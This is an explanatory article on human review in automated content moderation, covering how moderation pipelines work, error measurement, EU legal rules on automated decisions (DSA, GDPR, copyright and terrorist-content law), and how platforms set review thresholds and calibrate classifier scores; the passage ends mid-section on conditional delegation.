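# Human review in automated content moderation: random checks, priority review, moderator feedback and limits on automated final decisions

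## How automated moderation works and where people enter it

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform will keep, remove, or show to fewer people. Social media companies began with small teams of reviewers and fairly short lists of rules. Software now makes most of the decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is a body of outside experts that reviews how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, enforces its rules. A delegated decision is one that software makes and carries out without a person looking at the post first.

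People still do part of the moderation work, some of it required by laws, industry codes and the companies' own policies. In human review, a person examines a post, or a decision about a post, before or after the decision takes effect. What a reviewer can achieve depends a good deal on the stage at which the review happens.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Most large services follow roughly the same steps. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) gives the standard outline. The UK communications regulator wrote it after two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

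The first check on an uploaded picture is hash matching. Software turns the picture into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures already known to break the rules. If there is a match, the picture never appears. Perceptual hashes change little when someone crops or compresses the file, so they also catch altered copies. Papaevangelou and Votta note in *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) that platforms identify terrorist and copyrighted material mainly by hash matching, while hateful posts may need a mixture of software and human reviewers.

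Matching finds only content that someone has added to the database. In July 2024 the Oversight Board ruled on two nude images that users had made or altered with AI, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to its matching database based on press reports. The Indian image had no press coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked about it.

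A picture without a match goes live, typically within seconds, and classifiers then examine it, though on some services they do so before publication. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, such as a ban on nudity. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. A large language model can do the same job by processing the post together with the written rule, and Meta has begun to shift work to such models. The platform sets thresholds for the scores. It might automatically remove a post with a very high score, queue one with a middling score for human review, and take no action on one with a low score.

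One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned this step. A user in Brazil had posted a pink picture to Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top and eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical and educational purposes, but a nudity classifier removed the picture. After the Board's decision, Meta improved how its software detects text and other context in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change helped send an extra 2,500 posts to human reviewers, who made the final decision on posts that the software would previously have removed.

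Users can also flag posts. A flag is any signal from a user, an organisation or software that a post may break a rule or a law. Flagged posts that the software doesn't decide on by itself wait in a queue, which it usually orders by estimated harm. Ofcom explains that leaving a post up while it waits means more people see it if it does break the rules, while taking it down means more mistaken removals. A few services have people review everything before publication, but on most services a moderator sees only what a classifier or a user has already flagged.

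If the reviewer or the software finds a violation, the platform removes the post or shows it to fewer people, and may also penalize the account. Because software works quickly, penalties from several mistaken removals can add up and disable an account before a person reviews them.

The last step is appeal and, if it succeeds, restoration. The person who posted can usually contest a removal, and on some services users can also contest a decision to leave something up. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that, since EU rules gave users a right to appeal, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the companies' internal systems. Some users go on to independent dispute bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first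 half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

### Counting the errors

Moderation software can treat an acceptable post as violating, like the breast cancer picture (a false positive), or leave a violating post alone (a false negative). The Oversight Board gives a Polish example of a false negative, a Facebook post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems failed to detect the reference to suicide, and the Board overturned the company's original decision to leave the post up.

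Two measures describe how often each kind of error occurs. Precision is the share of detected posts that truly violate a rule. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system detects. It helps to work through some numbers (these are invented). Say a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 break a rule:

| | Breaks a rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System detects it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
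| System leaves it alone | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. There are 40 false positives and 20 false negatives. Prevalence, the share of all posts that violate a rule, is 1%.

When violations are rare, accuracy, the share of all posts that the system gets right, is almost useless for judging how well a system detects them. This system gets 9,940 of 10,000 posts right, or 99.4%, but one that never detected anything would score 99%.

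*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% after rounding, precision of 96% and recall of 52%, so by its own account its software missed nearly half of the violations. TikTok reported recall of 94%. For users' content, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% but recall of 0.15%, which at face value means that its systems caught only one or two of every thousand violations. Both figures could be correct if about 1% of the items violated a rule. However, YouTube reported recall of nearly 100% for advertisements, and a gap that wide may well come from how the company counted.

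Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A company can estimate precision by having people review what the system detected. To estimate recall, it has to find the 20 violating posts among the 9,880 that the system did not detect, and nobody has flagged most of those.

Appeals don't solve this problem, because the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses, depends on who appeals. Suppose the system removed all 120 detected posts in the table. If 30 of the 40 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 10 of the 80 whose posts were rightly removed do too, perfect reviewers will reverse 30 of the 40 appealed decisions. The overturn rate is then 75%, although only a third of the removals were wrong. For the same reason, the Commission's 30% can't be read as the error rate of all moderation.

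### Four points where a person can enter

People can review content before a decision, check randomly selected decisions afterwards, handle appeals, or help train the system. All four are called "human in the loop", which causes a lot of confusion because they do different things.

In review before the decision, a moderator opens a flagged post, considers the context and decides what to do with it. This is meant to get that particular decision right, but it causes delay. The moderator also sees only a narrow selection of posts, usually chosen by software. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million moderation decisions from late 2023. Even among the decisions that platforms described as not automated, software had detected the post in 72% of cases.

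In a random check, the platform samples decisions with known probabilities, and people review them to estimate how often the system errs. This does very little for individual users, whose posts will almost certainly not be sampled. But the sample can include posts that nobody flagged or appealed, even those the system left up, so the platform can use it to get a sound estimate of recall.

Appeals are meant to provide a remedy when a user objects to a decision. Users can supply context the software lacked, such as the fact that a post quoted a slur to condemn it. But the harm has often happened by then, and users who don't know about the appeal process or have given up on it get no remedy.

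In training, people label examples, and engineers use the labels to build or update a classifier. Papaevangelou and Votta point out that companies often outsource this work to poorer countries. Labelling is meant to improve the system as a whole, and an annotator can influence millions of later decisions without examining any of them. Any mistakes or biases in the labels will also spread through the system.

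One kind of review can't replace another. A company could employ thousands of annotators and answer every appeal within an hour without knowing how many violating posts its software leaves up. A well-designed random check could show that a system makes very few mistakes, but it wouldn't help the woman whose cancer post was removed.

### How much moderation runs without people

The largest public source on this question is a database created under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. When a platform removes or restricts something, it must send the user a statement of reasons and send the database a copy without personal data. In each statement, the platform itself reports whether software detected the item and whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated. The database doesn't include the moderated posts, as the European Commission's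 *General FAQ* explains, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether a decision was correct.

At the start of September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43% of decisions fully automated. That is the most current overall figure, but it isn't specific to social media, because the database also includes online marketplaces, which file enormous numbers of statements about product listings. Google Shopping alone supplied 68% of all statements in the database's first 100 days, according to Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's *The DSA Transparency Database* (2025).

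In a sample of social media moderation decisions from late 2023, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that 61% were fully automated, 31% partially automated and 8% not automated. The 61% figure is still cited, but it largely reflects TikTok, which reported 64% of the decisions and labelled the vast majority of its own fully automated. X (formerly Twitter) reported no automation.

Trujillo and colleagues have since analysed 630 million statements from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025. They don't report the overall share of fully automated decisions, but their platform figures allow a rough estimate. TikTok filed 169 million statements and labelled 91% of them fully automated, or 24% of the total. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partially automated, and X again reported almost entirely manual moderation. Even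 if the remaining platforms had fully automated every decision, the overall share could not be much above a third.

Full automation almost certainly didn't fall over the two years, although the reported share dropped from 61% to between a quarter and a third. The share of TikTok's decisions that were automated hardly changed, but TikTok now accounts for only 27% of the statements. The samples also differ, because Drolsbach and Pröllochs left out content from before 25 August 2023.

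The bigger difficulty is what companies mean by "partially automated". In its own transparency reports for mid-2023, Meta said it had removed content automatically in 94% of cases on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Yet it labelled no decision in the database fully automated, then or in late 2025. Meta uses human reviewers to assess the accuracy of its automated tools, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest in their earlier study that it may count this as human involvement. They object that no person takes part in the removal itself, and they seem right. Checking how accurate a system is doesn't mean that a person made its decisions. If they are correct about Meta's reasoning, the confusion over "human in the loop" also affects the official statistics.

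Other companies besides Meta have also given different figures in their own reports and in the database. TikTok reported that it removed 45% of non-advertising content automatically in September 2023, against 95% in the database for a partly overlapping period. That gap had mostly closed by late 2025, but Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn were then reporting far more automation in their own reports than in the database. X described its moderation as manual even though the decisions came almost instantly. Such comparisons have been easier since early 2026, when companies published the first transparency reports in a common EU format, with categories that match the database (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). For now, it seems wise to treat every automation share as self-described and to trust figures for single platforms over any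 total.

Another gap will remain even with better reporting, because platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. They file none when a classifier scores a post as harmless and leaves it up, although this is surely the most common delegated decision. The false negatives, harmful posts that the classifier missed, are among these unrecorded decisions.

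## What the law says about automated final decisions

EU law generally lets a platform remove a post before a person has looked at it. Under the DSA, the platform must disclose that it used software, and people have to get involved only if someone complains. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must consider every complaint, or whether qualified staff can instead supervise the complaint system and check samples of its work. An older limit in data protection law covers only automated decisions with serious consequences, and narrower rules apply to copyright, terrorist content and the press.

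### Software can make the first decision

Articles 14 to 17 of the DSA cover first decisions, and their rules on automation mostly require disclosure. In the text the Council of the European Union published in 2022, Article 14 requires companies to explain in their terms how they moderate content, including any "algorithmic decision-making, and human review". Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must give their purposes, accuracy indicators, possible error rate and any safeguards.

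Articles 16 and 17 concern individual decisions. Anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and the platform must tell that person if software handles the notice or decides on it. Platforms also owe users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop payments. The statement must disclose any automation used to find the post or decide what to do with it. In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, the legal scholar Enarsson (2025) quotes a TikTok statement about a hateful post that ends, "We have used automated measures in making this decision." Article 17 requires platforms to provide this information without being asked, although Enarsson writes that they provide it on request. The main exceptions to Article 17 are bulk commercial spam and users whose contact details the platform doesn't have.

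None of these articles requires a person to take part in the decision. Recital 54 is the clearest sign that lawmakers accepted this, because it describes platforms that restrict content on their own initiative, "including exclusively by automated means". Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties of their own.

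Article 14(4) gives some protection against careless automation by requiring companies to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for freedom of expression. A company that let a very inaccurate classifier delete posts might well break this rule, but the article sets no maximum error rate, so it is hard to say how inaccurate the classifier would have to be. Article 12 also entitles users to contact the company by some means other than a chatbot, which may let them talk to a person but does not get the decision reviewed.

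Companies often involve people in first decisions anyway. According to Enarsson, when someone reports a post to TikTok as illegal, the company first checks it against its own rules. If the post doesn't violate them, a moderator or legal specialist compares it with local law. Meta's software passes some posts to review teams, who make the final decision. Enarsson adds that outsiders know little about how reliably such software identifies posts that need human review.

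### Does a person have to consider every complaint?

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a removal, reduced visibility, a suspended account or lost income. People who flagged a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the article covers false negatives that someone reported. Small companies are exempt. Husovec (2024) points out in *Principles of the Digital Services Act* that the complaint system doesn't cover labels and warnings attached to posts.

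The crucial rule is Article 20(6), which has two halves. Platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and they may not leave these decisions entirely to software.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue for a loose reading of this rule that would let staff supervise at a high level without examining each complaint. They also rely on Recital 58, which says complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". They note that, grammatically, this phrase requires human review of the systems, not the complaints.

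They would have policy experts review statistically representative samples of decisions, rather than take a quick look at every complaint, and use the results to improve the software. Suppose software rejects 1,000 complaints and gets 100 of them wrong. If experts check 50 at random, they will find about five mistakes. From these the company can learn that it has a problem, and perhaps which kinds of posts cause it. But about 95 people will still have the wrong answer unless the company goes back through the remaining complaints.

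Griffin and Stallman are right about the grammar of the recital. EU lawmakers also could have written a stricter rule, as they had three years earlier in Article 17(9) of the Copyright Directive, under which "decisions" to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". The DSA has no equally direct sentence about complaints. If lawmakers had wanted staff to decide every complaint, "by appropriately qualified staff" would have been a more natural phrase than "under the supervision of".

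However, the second half of the rule, which says that platforms must not decide "solely on the basis of automated means", is hard to reconcile with sampling. It applies to decisions under Article 20(5), which requires the platform to send each complainant a reasoned decision about the content they complained about. If software rejects a complaint and sends the reply without anyone looking at either, that decision seems to rest solely on automated means, even if an expert checks a sample the following week.

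Supervising the system does not seem to be enough to make all its decisions partly human. Griffin and Stallman say that every moderation system is a hybrid, since engineers design the software and people supply the examples it learns from. But if that were enough, no decision would ever be solely automated and the second half would exclude nothing. Recital 54 would also make little sense, because it presupposes that exclusively automated decisions exist. And if supervision alone satisfied both halves of Article 20(6), the second half would be unnecessary.

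My reading of the wording would be too confident if it claimed that a person must do all the work.

Software could still sort the complaints, summarise them and recommend an outcome, as long as a person has a real say in each decision. Perhaps one person could even decide a batch of identical complaints together. This middle position fits the text best, but the question remains open, and Enarsson notes that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not given clear guidance.

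The stricter reading could delay obvious corrections, because Article 20(6) applies to all decisions on complaints, including those in the user's favour. If a second automated check finds that software shouldn't have removed a breast cancer picture, the platform must still wait for a person to be involved before it grants the complaint.

Other writers put more weight on the individual case, but few of them say outright that a person must examine every complaint. Husovec writes that humans must oversee decisions on complaints, and that users can expect at least a proper response to their objections. This is a useful test because a stock reply that ignores the user's explanation would fail it, whether a person or software sent it. Enarsson reads the DSA as requiring human review when a user contests a decision, and only then, which fits individual review better than sampling. Her main concern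 is that users must start the process, so a person may never review the cases of those who don't complain. She suggests that the law could require human review for some politically sensitive posts, such as those about armed conflict.

Human rights bodies have taken a similar position. The Council of Europe, in a 2018 recommendation, and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression have called on companies to ensure that human review is possible. This suggests that a user who asks for human review should get it, though it doesn't guarantee review of every decision.

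The digital rights group EFF goes further and recommends that human moderators decide all appeals. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF cites, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the software deleted 77% of nonviolent Arabic posts. With so many errors, human review of appeals would help the users who complained, but the company would also need to fix the software or switch it off. EFF therefore also asks for regular audits and endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society standards under which companies should automate removals only when they are highly confident in the quality of the process.

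### What the person is supposed to achieve

Part of the disagreement is about why a human should be involved at all. Griffin and Stallman quote six roles from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price. People can correct the system's errors and biases (corrective), give reasons that make its decisions more legitimate (justificatory), protect the dignity of those affected (dignitary), take responsibility when something goes wrong (accountability), connect the system with its users (interface), or keep their jobs ("warm body").

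Griffin and Stallman keep the corrective, justificatory and interface roles for complaints about moderation. They reject the warm body role because the jobs are often terrible, with low pay, constant monitoring and disturbing material. They doubt that having a badly treated worker on the other side of the world glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. They think the DSA's rules on liability and regulatory oversight already deal with accountability.

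Sampling works well for the corrective role, at least where the same mistake recurs. It does much less for the other two roles they keep, giving reasons and communicating with users. Both involve a particular person's complaint, and an expert who studies a sample doesn't do either for the people outside it. Their objection to the dignitary role also seems to be an objection to bad human review. A well-paid reviewer who reads the user's explanation and answers it might serve dignity quite well.

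They also argue that individual review isn't practical. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view that appeals alone would overwhelm any workforce of a realistic size. But a rough calculation casts doubt on this for EU complaints. By the European Commission's count, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems over roughly two years. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each complaint and works 1,600 hours a year, all the platforms together would need about 4,300 full-time reviewers. Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Griffin and Stallman.

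By the same calculation, first decisions would take around 400,000 reviewers, assuming five minutes for each of the 3.8 billion statements of reasons that platforms filed in 180 days. Both estimates are rough, because most of those statements probably concern product listings and the estimate for complaints leaves out training, translation and sudden peaks. Still, first decisions would need nearly a hundred times as many reviewers as complaints, which helps explain why requiring human review is much more realistic for complaints.

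The quality of review is a more serious problem than the number of reviewers. Griffin and Stallman describe moderators who work under strict quotas and have little time to consider context. They warn that heavier workloads would lead to more rubber-stamping, partly because people tend to defer to software (automation bias). The DSA does little to prevent this. It requires companies to report on the training and assistance they give moderators, but contains almost nothing on pay, working conditions or how much time a reviewer should have. It also does not define "appropriately qualified", although Husovec expects that future codes of conduct might do so.

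One sensible compromise is to match the effort put into review to the consequences of the decision. Griffin and Stallman would let almost anyone who loses access to a platform appeal to a human representative and have a real exchange with them, except in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. If the software's mistake caused the ban, the reviewer should also correct the training examples that contributed to it. Husovec partly agrees that procedures should be stronger for closed accounts and lost income than for a label on a sensitive post. Article 20(6) doesn't make this distinction, so a platform that used weaker procedures for minor complaints would be taking a legal risk.

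The DSA also has a financial mechanism that could make the dispute matter less. Under Article 21, the independent dispute bodies can't bind a platform, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Husovec, who proposed and tested this idea with Lenka Fiala before it became law, explains that platforms otherwise have an incentive to remove too much. Each mistake costs the platform little, so the costs give it a reason to fix the process behind the mistakes only if enough users go to an outside body.

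### The older limit in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban in principle, so it applies even if people don't object. Posts and account details are usually personal data, because the company can link them to someone, and the DSA leaves the GDPR in force. A moderation decision can therefore fall under both laws.

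The Article 29 Working Party, a former group of European data protection authorities, said in its guidelines that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In its view, a decision would still be "solely" automated if a moderator just clicked "confirm" on whatever the software proposed.

The Court of Justice also took a strict approach in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates credit scores, which banks use to decide on loans. After a lender refused someone a loan, the agency essentially argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

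In moderation, the classifier's score would correspond to the credit score and the moderator to the bank. If moderators nearly always follow the classifier, its output could count as a solely automated decision even though a person formally approved each removal. The judgment was about credit, so this is an analogy, but it seems a close one. A platform also can't settle the matter by labelling its decisions "partially automated" in the DSA database, as Pinterest does for 99% of them, because what matters is how much influence the person really has.

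Article 22 still leaves out decisions without serious effects. According to the Working Party, a "similarly significant" effect must be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention, for example because it could change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. Closing the account of a person who earns a living on the platform would surely qualify, while hiding one comment probably wouldn't. One could argue that every removal has a legal effect because the platform is enforcing a contract with the user, but then the word "significantly" would rarely matter in moderation cases.

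A company can still make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The DSA might count as such a law because it accepts automated moderation, and its statements of reasons and complaint system look like safeguards. However, none of its articles explicitly authorises solely automated decisions. The conditions are stricter when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which posts often reveal.

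If the DSA does provide the authorisation, the case for individual review is stronger. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people have an explicit right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71 of the GDPR lists human intervention as a suitable safeguard more generally. Someone who has lost an account could reasonably argue that a random check of other people's complaints doesn't meet that standard. Griffin and Stallman would give this person a human reviewer anyway, so in practice the two sides mainly disagree about smaller decisions.

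### Copyright, terrorist content and the press

The Copyright Directive has the most direct requirement for human review. Platforms often use filters to block uploads that contain protected music or film, but the filters can also block parodies and quotations that the law allows. If a user complains, a human must review any decision to keep the upload blocked. When the Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to the directive in 2022, it treated this procedure as one of the safeguards for lawful uploads.

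Under Article 5 of the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, platforms that use technical tools as part of their specific measures against such content must have safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", even if no one has complained. These safeguards are meant to prevent the removal of material that isn't terrorist content, and the regulation excludes journalism, education, art and research. A video of an attack could be propaganda or a news report, and software may have difficulty distinguishing the two.

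"Verification" suggests that people should check actual removals as well as the overall system, but the regulation doesn't specify how many removals they should check or when. Enarsson notes that the regulation doesn't prohibit automated moderation. Platforms normally have one hour to remove terrorist content after an order from the authorities, and companies that signed a voluntary EU code agreed to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours. She argues that such deadlines implicitly require automation, but that people are needed to understand context.

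Under the European Media Freedom Act, a very large platform that wants to suspend a media service or restrict its content must normally explain why beforehand and give the service 24 hours to respond. If the service complains afterwards, the platform has to give the complaint priority. The Act doesn't expressly require a human reviewer, though a person will probably read the service's response.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include content moderation. The European Commission can extend the list.

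| Rule | Decision covered | Human role required |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 14–17 | First decisions on posts and accounts, and on notices of illegal content | None, but the platform must disclose automation |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Decisions on users' complaints | Supervision by qualified staff, and no solely automated decisions; lawyers disagree about whether a person must consider each complaint |
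| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person with real influence on the decision, unless an exception with safeguards applies |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Decisions to block or remove uploads that users contest | Human review of the decision |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5 | Use of technical tools against terrorist content | Human oversight and verification, with no fixed amount |
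| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Restrictions on media services by very large platforms | None stated, but the media service normally gets reasons and 24 hours to respond first |

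## Choosing which decisions to delegate to the machine

Because EU law lets software make most first decisions alone, platforms can largely choose which posts a person reviews. They typically send reviewers only the posts that score between two thresholds. Software removes posts above the upper one and leaves up posts below the lower one.

The middle group has to be small because human reviewers can check only a small fraction of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a Meta figure from mid-2023 of 60 billion Facebook posts a month. If each of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers checked one post a minute for 160 hours a month, they could review about one post in 400.

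It makes sense for moderators to spend their limited time on posts the software is uncertain about, because when it is confident and correct, a reviewer usually just confirms its decision. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) simulated a moderator with limited time and found that sending the most uncertain comments for review worked better than sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

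### Deriving the thresholds from costs

The two-threshold rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version, in which every error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. The classifier should decide only if its chance of being wrong is below c. If c is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8.

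In moderation, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrong removal costs 1, a missed violation costs 4 and a review costs 0.2 (these numbers are invented). If p is the probability that a post breaks a rule, the expected costs are:

- 4p for leaving the post up
- 1 − p for removing it
- 0.2 for reviewing it, if reviewers never make mistakes

If p is the probability that a post breaks the rules, leaving it up has an expected loss of 4p, removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and reviewing it has a loss of 0.2. Leaving the post up is therefore better than review when p is below 0.05, and removal is better than review when p is above 0.80. People should review everything in between. A platform with no reviewers would have a single threshold at 0.20, where 4p equals 1 − p.

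The weights given to errors and reviews are partly value judgements. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses the same model but gives a missed violation a weight of 5, a wrong removal 1 and a review 0.5. People would then review only posts with a probability of violation between 0.10 and 0.50, mainly because reviews have a higher weight.

A company that doesn't want to put a number on how bad each error is can instead limit how often errors happen. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) allowed their system to miss at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of acceptable ones. They then chose thresholds of 0.031 and 0.80, which met both limits with the fewest reviews.

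### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers get 10% of posts wrong, whether or not the post breaks a rule. A review still costs 0.2, but there is also a 10% chance of an error. The expected cost becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 4p + 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.3p. Comparing this with the other two options gives thresholds of about 0.08 and 0.54, so the review band is much narrower:

| Reviewers' error rate | Leave up below | Remove above |
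|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 37.5% or more | 0.20 | 0.20 (no review) |

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one. Most posts with high scores break a rule, so the main risk of review is that a reviewer wrongly leaves one up, which counts as a loss of 4. For a post with a 70% chance of violating a rule, the expected loss is 0.30 with automatic removal and 0.51 with review.

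The value of human review depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Sending a post to a person can make the outcome worse on average, even before counting the reviewer's time. A platform therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy before it can set sensible thresholds. A single error rate is too simple, since reviewers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous posts.

The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes a method called learning to defer. Engineers compare reviewers' past decisions with the correct answers and train the system to predict whether software or a person will do better on a given post. In principle, the system could then avoid sending people the kinds of posts they usually get wrong. But someone has to establish the correct answers first.

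Another objection to fixed thresholds, from Lykouris and Weng, is that they don't account for how busy the reviewers are. A band that works on a quiet morning may produce a long backlog during a crisis. They propose sending a post to review only if the expected loss from an automated decision exceeds the estimated loss from delaying other posts. This did substantially better in their simulations than rules that didn't account for congestion, but Lykouris and Weng assumed that reviewers always judge posts correctly.

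### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The cost calculations work only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of a violation. Out of 1,000 posts with that score, about 800 will break a rule.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculates it from a model's confidence in its own answer, so a violation score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence that a post is acceptable. Researchers group the predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 80% right, and 400 with 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration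 error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

Liu and colleagues tested nine language models that screen chatbot conversations and found that they tended to be overconfident. Several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average calibration error for any model was 14 points on users' messages and 11 points on chatbots' replies.

Yadav found a similar problem with a cheap commercial model on 142,658 public comments. In ordinary traffic, when the model gave a comment a toxicity score of 0.97, only 49% of human raters on average had called it toxic. With the invented costs above, removing such a comment appears to cost 0.03. If the true probability is 0.49, removal costs 0.51, and the platform should have sent the comment to a person. (The share of raters who object to a comment isn't quite the probability that it breaks a rule, so this is only an approximation.)

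Newer models aren't necessarily much better. Yadav also tested 14 leading language models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and their calibration errors ranged from 5 to 19 points. But he compared them on only 56 comments, so their ranking is unreliable.

Engineers can partly correct the scores afterwards. In Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), all six general-purpose language models tested were overconfident on about 1,400 harmful and harmless items. Hu used temperature scaling, which pulls all of a model's scores towards 0.5 using a single number fitted to labelled examples. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

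Temperature scaling doesn't change which posts get the lowest confidence scores. If a platform always reviews the 5% of posts with the lowest scores, people see the same posts before and after the correction. The correction helps only if the thresholds are fixed numbers, because the changed scores then move some posts into the review band. Good calibration also doesn't make a model good at moderation. The best-calibrated of Hu's five ranked models missed 54% of the harmful items.

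Calibration can also fail when the posts change, as when users adopt new slang or the platform expands to another country. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues chose their thresholds using English posts, then tested the system on 3,017 posts in English and in a mixture of Tamil and English. The two versions were supposed to mean the same thing, but 26.5% of the decisions changed. The share of posts sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%.

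The system also let through fewer hateful posts, 1.1% instead of 4.0%, but reviewers' workload more than doubled with no change in what the posts said. The researchers generated the mixed-language posts with software and threw out about a quarter as unsuitable, so results for real posts might differ.

### Confident mistakes never reach a reviewer

Even a perfectly calibrated system makes mistakes outside the review band. Suppose 900,000 posts fall below the lower threshold, with an average score of 0.01. About 9,000 of them break a rule, and the platform has decided that finding them isn't worth the cost of review. If the scores are badly calibrated, the number could be 90,000, and the review queue might look the same.

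Retraining the model on reviewers' decisions won't necessarily correct its confident mistakes. Lykouris and Weng point out that reviewers label only the posts the system sends them, so the new training data contain few of those mistakes. They propose sending some posts to reviewers just to get labels. To find out how many mistakes the model makes, a platform needs random checks that include posts with very high and very low scores.

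Some confident mistakes happen because a post is unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones, and a system can withhold a decision on either. A middling score may indicate an ambiguous post, but a model can give a very high or low score to something entirely new, so the platform would need a separate test for novelty.

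Other confident mistakes involve posts that people disagree about. The model gave one sarcastic comment in Yadav's data a toxicity score of 0.96, although only 30% of raters called it toxic. Across the whole set, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the comments that raters disagreed about most.

Yadav got better results by asking the model about specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measuring how uncertain its answers were. Yet sending the comments with uncertain answers to people was hardly better than choosing at random when the aim was to reduce the total penalty for errors and reviews. In his model, removing a comment on which raters split evenly has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as the penalty for a review. A platform might still want people to make these decisions because they require a value judgement. The method also failed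 to identify disagreement on a second dataset about hate speech, so it would need testing on each platform's own posts.

### Letting people decide where the model can act alone

Thresholds depend on the model's scores, so they don't help much if the scores are unreliable. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested an alternative in which people study a model's behaviour before launch and write rules about when to trust it.

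Each rule in the experiment was a keyword. If someone chose "you", the system would act on comments that contained it and that the model predicted to be toxic. It would ignore the model's predictions for comments that didn't match any rule. The word "you" is harmless on its own, but the model was good at telling whether a Wikipedia comment used it in a personal attack.

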